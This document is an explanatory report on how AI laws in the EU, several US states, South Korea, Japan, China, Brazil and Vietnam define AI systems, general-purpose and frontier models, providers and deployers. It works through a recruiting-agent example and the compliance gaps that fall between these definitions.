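# How AI laws define AI systems, general-purpose models, providers and deployers, and what falls between the definitions

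## Why definitions decide which AI rules apply

An AI law is a statute or regulation that places duties on people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence, such as testing a product before selling it, publishing a safety plan, or telling rejected job applicants that software played a part in the decision. China issued rules for generative AI in 2023. The European Union adopted the best known of these laws, the AI Act, in 2024, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. Several US states, South Korea, Japan and Vietnam have since passed AI laws, and Brazil's Congress is considering a bill.

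Each of these laws applies only to the products, companies and events it defines, usually in its opening articles. A product outside those definitions is not subject to that law's AI-specific duties, such as testing, documentation and incident reporting, however much harm it could do. Other laws still apply. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race, for example, breaks discrimination law with or without an AI statute.

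### Models, systems and the people who handle them

Most of the definitions rest on a few technical ideas, including the difference between an AI model and an AI system. A model is a mathematical object made up of an architecture and billions of numbers called weights, which together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Someone has to add an interface, filters and connections to other software before anyone can use the model, and the finished product is an AI system.

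A developer sets a model's weights by training it, which means running huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate six operations per weight for each token of training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, so this model would be in its top tier. Most US state laws on frontier models, meaning the most compute-intensive general models, start at 10^26, and this model would be below that threshold.

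Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a narrower job. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens of hiring records would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, one fifteen-thousandth of the original training run. Outsiders can freely fine-tune an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights for download. An AI agent plans a task and carries out several steps with little human involvement, operating other software such as a calendar or an email account.

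An AI product usually involves several companies before it affects anyone. One company trains the model, another (the downstream modifier) may fine-tune it, and someone builds a system around it. A business then buys that system and uses it on customers, staff or applicants. In EU law, the provider is roughly whoever develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the business that uses the system. US state laws mostly say "developer" instead of "provider".

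Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it on hiring data. It uses the model to build a recruiting agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and writes to them. The firm sells the agent to employers in the EU, the five US states with laws in the table below, South Korea, China, Brazil, Japan and Vietnam.

### The chain of tests

Whether the firm owes anything to anyone under an AI law depends on five questions.

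1. Is the product a covered thing, such as an AI system, a general-purpose model or an automated decision tool?
2. Does the company hold a covered role, such as provider, developer or deployer?
3. Is the product in a tier that carries this duty? A CV ranker and a spam filter can both be AI systems and still come under very different rules.
4. Has the triggering event happened? In the EU it is usually placing on the market, the first supply of a product to others there. Elsewhere it may be a decision about a person, or an accident.
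5. Does the law cover the territory where the company does business, or where the product affects people?

A regulator has to establish all five. The company needs only one "no", and the duty is gone.

Colorado's new statute on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, roughly covers software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings or similar outputs for decisions about individuals. It applies only where the output materially influences a decision in one of seven fields. Employment is one of them, so the recruiting firm's agent, which ranks applicants, is covered. The firm is a developer because it sells the agent, and each employer that uses it is a deployer. The statute uses the list of seven fields instead of risk tiers, and it imposes no duties for a product in any other field.

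Different events trigger the firm's and the employer's duties. The firm must give employers documentation on the agent's intended uses, training data and limits, but only if it marketed, configured or licensed the agent for decisions of this kind. An employer must notify an applicant before using the agent on them. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has thirty days to explain what part the agent played. The applicant can then ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Both the firm's and the employer's duties apply to persons "doing business in Colorado", and the people protected include job applicants resident in the state.

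Changing one fact can change which rules apply, even if the model's weights and any bias they contain stay the same. If the agent only formatted CVs for a recruiter to read, the Colorado law would not cover it. If the firm had built the agent for its own hiring and never supplied it to others, the firm would not be a developer, but as an employer it would still be a deployer. If the firm did no business in Colorado, it would be neither.

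In the EU, the rules for an AI system depend mostly on its risk level. The European Commission describes four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and inferring workers' emotions. The second is high risk, and the Commission's examples include "CV-sorting software for recruitment". The third carries transparency duties, and the lowest carries almost no duties. General-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, are classified separately into two tiers, and placement in the upper tier depends partly on training compute.

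That figure comes from the company itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use. Until it does, a provider's tier depends partly on the compute figures it reports.

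Definitions also determine which authority enforces the rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, the AI Office generally has exclusive power over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both. The recruiting firm built its agent on someone else's model, so a national authority would normally supervise the agent, unless the firm fine-tuned the model heavily enough to become the provider of a new one.

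### Where the laws stand in December 2026

Every test also depends on the calendar, because a duty that has not yet started binds nobody.

| Law | Main object | Status | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | AI systems, by use; general-purpose AI models | In force, applying in stages | Bans since 2 February 2025; transparency duties and enforcement against general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
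| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Signed July 2026, not yet in effect | January 2027; independent audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decision-making technology | Signed 14 May 2026, duties not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
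| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | AI systems, mainly bans on certain harmful purposes | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI systems, with added duties for high-impact uses and very large models | In force, with an initial grace period for fines | 22 January 2026 |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | In force | 15 August 2023 |
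| Brazil PL 2338/2023 | AI systems, by risk | Bill, before the Chamber of Deputies | Senate approval 10 December 2024; still before the Chamber on 5 November 2026 |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | AI policy and voluntary cooperation, without penalties | In force | Fully since 1 September 2025 |
| Vietnam Law on Artificial Intelligence | AI systems, by risk | In force, with transition periods for existing systems | 1 March 2026 |

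The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to its recitals, the duties were postponed because technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance were late. The transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date, according to the law firm COBALT, but providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic output. A ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect the same day.

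The Commission has started to use its powers over general-purpose models. Uuk reports that in November the Commission sent further questions to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and what each company had changed since.

Colorado delayed the start of its 2024 AI act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and then replaced the act. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued, and on 27 April a federal court stayed enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general, the National Law Review reports. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later. The new law imposes far fewer duties on a recruiting tool's makers and users. Most of the remaining duties concern disclosure, and Davis Polk reports that the legislature dropped mandatory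 risk-management programs, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care.

The new date, 1 January 2027, is fairly firm but not certain. Davis Polk says it depends on the attorney general finishing the implementing rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the new act has made many of xAI's claims moot. The attorney general took comments on draft rules from August until at least 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), and the October draft kept the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least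 twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objects that this does not bind future enforcement.

Brazil's Senate approved the country's AI bill unanimously in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not yet voted on it. The Chamber's president had agreed to a floor vote on 27 May 2026, but TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) describes how political deadlock and the electoral calendar prevented it. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. By 1 October, 37 other proposals had been attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é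 analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, eleven days after the runoff, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Sectoral regulators have written their own rules in the meantime. The federal medical council, for instance, forbids AI systems to communicate a diagnosis directly to a patient, but no such rule covers recruiting in general.

So in December 2026, the firm can sell its agent in Paris if it complies with the transparency duties and the general bans. The high-risk duties are still a year away. In Denver, the new act imposes no duties on the firm until January 2027. In São Paulo, there is no AI statute to comply with.

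### Gaps, and the choice to use them

A compliance gap is a mismatch between how a product can affect people and what an AI law requires anyone to do. There are three kinds.

Some products fall outside the definition altogether. Colorado's act excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Yet a recruiter who has one-line summaries of four hundred CVs will mostly read the summaries, and one that omits an applicant's best job can lead to rejection just as a low score can. The size of this gap depends on the attorney general's rules about when an output "materially influences" a decision. The draft rules contain a presumption on that point, which the Chamber of Commerce wants narrowed.

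In other cases the definition covers the product, but no one has the developer's duties. Say an employer in Denver buys a general data-analysis tool and turns it into a CV ranker for its own use. The act exempts the original maker because an unaffiliated company changed the tool's intended use. It also exempts the employer from the developer's duties because the employer built the ranker for internal purposes. As deployer, the employer must still give applicants notices and an explanation. But it must supply details such as the sources of personal data only to the extent that it "receives the necessary information from the developer", and the ranker has no developer to provide it.

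The remaining kind is a product that fits the definition and has someone responsible for it, but falls under lighter rules than its risk would suggest. Under the EU's transition rule, for example, a high-risk system lawfully on the EU market before the high-risk duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The amending regulation extends this exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. A recruiting agent first sold in November 2027 could remain exempt for years, while an identical agent first sold that December would be subject to all the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption has no end date for systems used by private employers, although an agent whose maker keeps rebuilding it may soon lose it.

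Legislators sometimes anticipate a gap and try to prevent it. When the EU stopped applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly to machinery this year, it also ordered the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028 "to avoid a legal gap".

Regulatory arbitrage means deliberately arranging a product or business to come under lighter rules, with no matching fall in risk. A company can also fall into a gap without knowing it, because some gaps are accidents of drafting. If two firms launch recruiting agents in the EU in November 2027, one because its product is ready and the other because it rushed out an early version to secure the exemption, both use the same gap but only the second is engaged in arbitrage. A firm that removes the ranking function, so that recruiters read the CVs themselves, also escapes some duties, but it lowers the risk too,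 as legislators hoped companies would. These cases can be very hard to tell apart from outside, though internal documents would distinguish them, and a cluster of launches just before a deadline might too.

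## What counts as an AI system

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, traces almost every legal definition of AI to one of four sources. Drafters often copied the wording whole, even in laws with very different aims. The two main sources are a US defence act of 2018 and a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The other two are an American bill on automated decisions, which matters for Colorado, and the EU's wording on general-purpose models.

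### The defence act and the OECD

The John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act of August 2018 contains the first definition of AI that the US Congress enacted. It is a list of five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one:

1. it performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or learns from experience;
2. it solves tasks that require human-like perception, planning, learning or communication;
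3. its makers designed it to think or act like a human;
4. it is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
5. its makers designed it to act rationally, pursuing goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

Congress wanted a common vocabulary for the Defense Department's plans and budgets. A broad definition does little harm there, but it does more in a law with penalties. Mark Dalton, a contributor to the handbook, points out that the text doesn't specify how much oversight counts as "significant", and that the fourth alternative could cover basic statistics. Later federal texts still use the definition, including the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a 2025 White House budget office memorandum on how agencies use AI.

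Far more later definitions derive from the OECD's. In its 2019 version, an AI system is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress built on that wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and Presidents Biden and Trump used the act's definition in six executive orders. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the OECD's ideas to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes an intelligent agent that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on that environment.

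In November 2023 the OECD changed "human-defined objectives" to "explicit or implicit objectives" in its definition and added "content" to the list of outputs, which put chatbots and image generators clearly in scope. It also added a sentence on adaptiveness. The most important change for what follows is that a system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", rather than simply making predictions. The OECD wrote its revision with the EU's draft in mind, and the EU put nearly the same words into the AI Act. Colorado's 2024 act, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, California's SB 53 and the Brazilian bill all follow the revised version, each with its own edits.

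### The seven elements of the EU definition

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025) interpret Article 3(1) of the AI Act by splitting its definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The system must be "machine-based", meaning it runs on hardware and software. The Commission counts quantum computers as machine-based, as well as biological systems that can compute.

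An AI system must also work with "varying levels of autonomy", which excludes only systems under full manual control. A program qualifies even if a person types in every input, provided the program produces the output itself and nobody has specified that output exactly.

The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning it can keep learning while in use. The word "may" makes this element optional. If it were required, the definition would exclude most chatbots, because their weights usually stay fixed after release.

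A system also needs "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer can encode an objective directly, for example as an error rate to minimise, or an observer can deduce it from the system's behaviour. The objective differs from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. An office AI assistant's objective might be to answer questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks.

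The definition also requires outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". In the Commission's hiring example, a suggested candidate is a recommendation if a person evaluates the suggestion, and a decision if the employer's software applies it automatically. Finally, the outputs must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments", which covers both a robot arm and a flow of data.

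An ordinary payroll program could meet all six of these conditions. It runs on a computer, calculates each payslip by itself, has an objective and triggers a bank transfer. It falls outside the Act because it lacks the remaining element, inference.

Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model on a new input. The Commission reads the word more broadly, so that it also covers the building phase, when developers use certain techniques to derive the model. One is machine learning, as in a spam filter that learns from thousands of emails people have labelled as spam or not spam. The others are "logic- and knowledge-based" techniques, as in early medical diagnosis programs, which reasoned to a conclusion from facts and rules written by specialists. Recital 12 of the Act, an explanatory passage in its preamble, states that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules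 defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who contributed to the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, thinks "infers" is a poor choice of word because it suggests thought to most readers. She also argues that it excludes systems long called AI, such as the rule-based chatbot ELIZA and the chess computer Deep Blue, while the definition as a whole covers traditional weather forecasting, which few people would call AI. Rumman Chowdhury, another contributor, reads the almost identical sentence in Colorado's 2024 act as covering rule-based systems. Since specialists disagree about whether a rule-based program infers, a small company's lawyer cannot be certain either. The EU has at least issued a recital and guidelines on the question.

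### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition. Basic data processing includes database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. Classical heuristics are fixed problem-solving methods, such as a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each position by a formula. Simple prediction systems do little more than take averages, for example by forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean. The fourth kind is systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods, including machine learning models that approximate the behaviour of clouds inside a physics-based weather forecast.

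The Commission excludes databases and chess formulas from the definition because they do not learn from data. It also excludes software that takes averages and software that speeds up established methods, though it accepts that these may use machine learning or have some capacity to infer. Its reasons are that a basic statistical rule would perform as well, or that the software does not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats long use of a method as a sign that the software does not.

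This second line of reasoning is hard to find in Article 3(1), which contains no exception for old or modest methods. A court could accept that such a system infers without considering how old or modest its method is. The examples are also not entirely consistent. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI, yet a chess program that looks ahead is carrying out a search. Tomić and Štimac, whose work Sun and colleagues review, object more generally that the EU definition is too conceptual to apply in practice without a more concrete one beside it.

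Simple methods can also do serious harm. B Cavello, writing about a US bill on automated decisions, defends a definition broad enough to include spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet is consequential when someone uses it to make a consequential decision. Canada's directive on automated decisions in government likewise covers both regression and rules-based systems. The Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act listed "statistical approaches" among the covered techniques. The final Act dropped that wording, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* still quotes it as if it were the law.

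The Commission has reasonable grounds for a narrow definition. If the definition covered every program, the term "AI" would be meaningless, and the weather and satellite systems among the Commission's examples don't threaten anyone's rights. But the Commission also notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, because its risk tiers exclude them later. A broad definition would therefore have placed very little burden on the makers of harmless software. The narrow definition matters most for simple tools in sensitive uses such as lending and hiring.

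### How the other laws differ

| Law | What it defines | Inference | Autonomy | Comparison with human cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI system | Required | Required, at any level above none | No |
| Colorado, 2024 act (replaced) | AI system | Required | Not mentioned | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decision-making technology | Not required | Not mentioned | No |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | AI system | Required | Not mentioned | No |
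| California SB 53 | AI model | Required | Varying levels | No |
| Brazil PL 2338/2023 (bill) | AI system | Required | Differing degrees | No |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI, and AI system | One of several listed capabilities | Varying degrees, with adaptability | Yes |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | AI-related technology | Not a separate test | Not mentioned | Yes |
| China, interim measures | Generative AI technology, and services using it | Not required | Not mentioned | No |

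Texas defines an AI system in nearly the same words as Colorado's 2024 act, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Neither text mentions autonomy, but this changes little, because almost any program that produces its own output is autonomous enough to meet the EU definition. A more important difference is that the Texas law has nothing like recital 12 of the EU AI Act, so a Texas court would have to decide for itself whether a program that applies hand-written rules "infers".

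Brazil's Senate stayed close to the OECD definition, describing a system that has differing degrees of autonomy and makes inferences from the data or information it receives. California's SB 53 also uses the OECD's wording, but to define an "artificial intelligence model". Something that infers outputs from inputs with some level of autonomy is therefore an AI system under EU law and an AI model under SB 53.

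Colorado has switched to a different type of definition. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes the 2024 act as dealing with "artificial intelligence systems" and the new one as dealing with automated decisions. The new wording resembles that of the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in 2019 that Congress never passed. The bill covered any computational process that makes a decision or helps a person make one. Colorado's definition applies however the software works, but the technology must process personal data and use computation to generate output that somebody uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual.

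The Colorado General Assembly narrowed this broad definition with a long list of exclusions. It excluded calculators, databases, spell-checkers and web hosting. It also excluded general chatbots, provided that nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their acceptable use policies forbid that use. The statute has no general test that excludes technologies without machine learning, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the exclusions as covering a broad range of them. The statute mentions machine learning only in the exclusion for spreadsheets.

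South Korea's act defines both AI and AI systems. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, AI means human intellectual abilities, such as learning, inference and understanding language, reproduced by electronic means. An AI system is an AI-based system with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptability whose predictions, recommendations and decisions can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, while the definition of AI is closer to the American defence act's idea of human-like tasks. The Korean act also treats adaptability as more of a requirement than the EU text, where it is optional. On a strict reading, a model with fixed weights might not qualify, though "varying degrees" leaves room for very low adaptability. Critics in South Korea have complained that the definition covers too much. In *One Law Sets South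 Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), the technology policy think tank ITIF urges the National Assembly to narrow it to systems that create "novel governance challenges".

Japan's act is about technology in general. In the Future of Privacy Forum's translation, Article 2 covers technologies needed for functions that "substitute for the intellectual abilities" involved in human cognition, reasoning and judgment, as well as information-processing systems that use those technologies. The Government of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025) uses the word 代替 (substitution). The act therefore defines AI by the human ability a machine replaces, while the OECD defines it by how the machine produces its output. Much ordinary software also replaces some human judgment, but the act's vagueness places little burden on companies because it has no penalties.

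China's 2023 interim measures define generative AI technology rather than AI systems. The term covers models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. The measures impose duties on those who use this technology to offer a service to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover a simple public chatbot but not a program that only produces a credit score, however sophisticated it is.

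### Four borderline products

Suppose a lender predicts repayment with a linear regression, one of the oldest methods in statistics. The lender takes records of past borrowers and finds the numbers that make the formula's errors as small as possible (strictly, the sum of the squared errors). The result might be:

predicted share of the loan repaid = 0.60 + 0.004 × income in thousands of euros − 0.08 × missed payments

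An applicant who earns €50,000 and has missed two payments scores 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.16, or 0.64. A lender with a cut-off of 0.70 refuses the loan.

It is uncertain whether this formula is an AI system in the EU. Its three numbers came from labelled examples, which matches the European Commission's description of supervised machine learning. But the Commission's guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in the passage on established mathematical methods, and the sentence is ambiguous. It may exclude only software that speeds up or approximates a regression, or it may exclude regressions themselves. The Commission's statement that "those models" do not go beyond basic data processing supports the wider exclusion. Yet the Commission defines basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, and fitting a regression is learning from data. The narrower exclusion fits the Act better.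 Relying on the wider one would be risky for a lender, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The full set of high-risk duties applies if the formula is an AI system, and none of them apply if it isn't. In Colorado, the formula clearly counts because it turns personal data into a score for a lending decision.

Suppose the lender has no data and its credit manager writes the rules by hand: refuse anyone with an income below €20,000, refuse anyone with three missed payments, and accept the rest. This program is outside the EU definition, since a person defined all the rules and the program only executes them. But it is close to an expert system, whose rules are also written by hand. The Commission counts expert systems as AI because they combine their rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. Many commercial rules engines can do this too. A bank that starts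 with three fixed rules and gradually adds hundreds of interacting ones could therefore come under the EU definition without ever training a model, whereas Colorado's definition already covered the first three rules.

A recruiter might rank job applicants in a spreadsheet by giving three points for a degree and one for each year of experience, then sorting by score. In the EU, a standard spreadsheet without AI functions is clearly outside the definition, even if the employer rejects everyone below row twenty without reading further. Colorado exempts the spreadsheet only if it requires human analysis and uses no machine learning. If the employer's software automatically sends rejections to everyone below row twenty, the Colorado exemption no longer applies, though the same file can still fall outside the EU definition.

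An AI agent's orchestration code is the software that sends instructions to a model, reads its replies, runs the tools it requests and keeps a record of earlier steps. The code and a connected model together are clearly an AI system. Without a model, the code is usually a hand-written loop that cannot produce a plan or an answer, and it would normally fall outside the EU definition. It could fall inside if its developers had built in a planner that searches for the best sequence of steps, because search methods are on the Commission's list of AI techniques. Colorado's law addresses unfinished products directly by including anyone who develops a component for use in a covered decision tool. China's measures might also cover orchestration code as one of their "related technologies", though their duties depend on a service being offered to the public.

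### Where the model stops and the system begins

Orchestration code, which contains no model, is a hard case partly because legislators have paid much less attention to defining models than systems. Sun and colleagues searched official documents from the EU, the US, China and international bodies, and screened 896 academic records, of which they kept 37. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". Those totals include some duplicates, but the definitions differ more in quality than in number. Definitions of a model tend to be sparse and second-hand. Many describe a model only as part of a system, or define a special type of model without defining "model" itself. The EU AI Act, for example, defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

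Successive OECD papers made the meaning of "model" even less clear. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment, which the rest of the system consults before it acts. In 2022 it merged this idea with the "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs. By 2024 a single OECD memorandum described a model as a system component, a representation, a function from inputs to outputs, a simulation of how the world changes and a policy for choosing actions. The technology had changed in the meantime. A large language model does not obviously represent an environment, and it often determines the system's actions itself. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for the EU than for the OECD, because the AI Act gives providers of models and providers of systems different duties, while the OECD's definition deliberately leaves legal responsibility aside.

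The Act distinguishes models from systems only roughly. Under Recital 97, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, "for example a user interface". This separates a file of weights from a finished chatbot but does not classify the parts in between. The Commission's guidelines on AI systems expressly do not address the difference between systems and general-purpose models. A provider may add a hidden set of standing instructions, a database for the model to use or a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The filter can itself be a trained model. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that a company trains and attaches to someone else's model, is similarly hard to classify. Sun and colleagues would count the adapter as part of the model, and the instructions and database as parts of the system only.

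Developers' own labels have shifted too. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has called the equivalent document a "system card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document describes product-level safety filtering. The labels show that what a customer buys as a "model" often includes parts that a regulator might assign to the system.

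Two cases outside AI law suggest why the boundary between model and system can matter. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered ChatGPT offline, partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures for users, but these were changes to the service, and traces of the data may have remained in the model's weights. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the model's maker, because it found that components they had added drew out the obscene replies. Tracing harm to specific components in this way requires access to the product's design, which an injured user seldom has.

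### The recruiting agent

The small firm's recruiting agent, which ranks applicants and writes to them, is clearly an AI system under EU law. It runs on computers and produces rankings without anyone specifying them. Its developers built the underlying model with machine learning, so it meets the inference requirement. Its rankings are recommendations, its emails are content, and if it rejects applicants by itself, its outputs also include decisions.

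The agent also fits the wording in Colorado, Texas, Brazil and South Korea, and Japan's broader idea of AI-related technology. California's SB 53 would treat the model as an AI model, but the law's main duties concern only the largest models. In China, the model counts as generative AI technology because it can write text. It is less clear whether a tool that the firm sells only to employers counts as a service to the public there.

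The firm could change the design so that the model only extracts each applicant's degree and years of experience from their CV, and a fixed points formula ranks the applicants. In the EU the product would still be an AI system, because the definition applies to the whole product and part of it still infers. But if the firm sold the formula separately as an ordinary spreadsheet, the spreadsheet would be outside the definition, and the remaining AI system would no longer rank anyone.

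## General-purpose, foundation and frontier models

Some AI laws regulate models directly, regardless of what anyone builds with them. Their drafters meant to cover a small group of large models that can do many kinds of work and that other companies build products on. Inference doesn't distinguish these models from others, because a spam filter's model infers just as a chatbot's does. Legislators have instead used breadth of ability and training compute, and some have added the developer's revenue.

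### The EU's two tiers

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of systems, however the provider supplies it. The definition includes models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, for example by predicting the next word of a text, but does not require this kind of training. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

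It is unclear how many tasks make a "wide range", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test that companies can apply more easily. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text. The threshold is based on a recital under which models with at least a billion weights and a large amount of training data count as general. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, a model with a billion weights would reach 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

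The European Commission tells companies that the test is "not an absolute rule". A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech passes both parts, since it generates text, but the Commission doesn't count it as general-purpose because it can do only one narrow job. A chess model of the same size is also too narrow, and it fails the language part. A model that designs proteins would usually be excluded for similar reasons, even if someone could use it to make a dangerous toxin. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can "exceptionally" count if it is general and competent enough.

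A general-purpose AI model can be classified in the upper tier, as a model with systemic risk, in two ways. One is by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, this total includes the compute used for pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

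Providers must estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They can argue that the model still falls short of the most advanced ones, but they must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the upper-tier duties continue while the Commission considers it. The Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason to leave the tier, because it regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case for leaving the tier once its rivals have moved far ahead, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

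The Commission can also designate a model for the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must take into account, including the number of weights, the training data, compute, benchmark results and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The capability criteria include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. A model that operates other software unusually well could therefore enter the upper tier even if it was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

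On the Commission's reading, a model is in the upper tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only compute figures trigger the duty to notify. If a company used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that matched the best in the world, it would have the upper tier's safety duties but would not have to tell the Commission, which would have to find out about the model on its own.

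### Frontier models in three US states

California's SB 53 is the template for the state laws. Its text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly the same definitions.

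| Term | Wording | Differences between the states |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | An AI model "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | None |
| Frontier model | A foundation model whose training took computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | None; all three also count the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
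| Frontier developer | California and New York: "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used or "intends to use" enough compute | Illinois: "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model", with no mention of intention |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million in the preceding calendar year | None |

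Because the definitions in California and New York refer to intention, a company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day of the run. The Illinois wording, "initiates the training of", probably has the same effect. But if the company abandoned the run at 8 × 10^25 operations, it could argue under the Illinois wording that it never initiated the training of a frontier model, because no such model ever existed.

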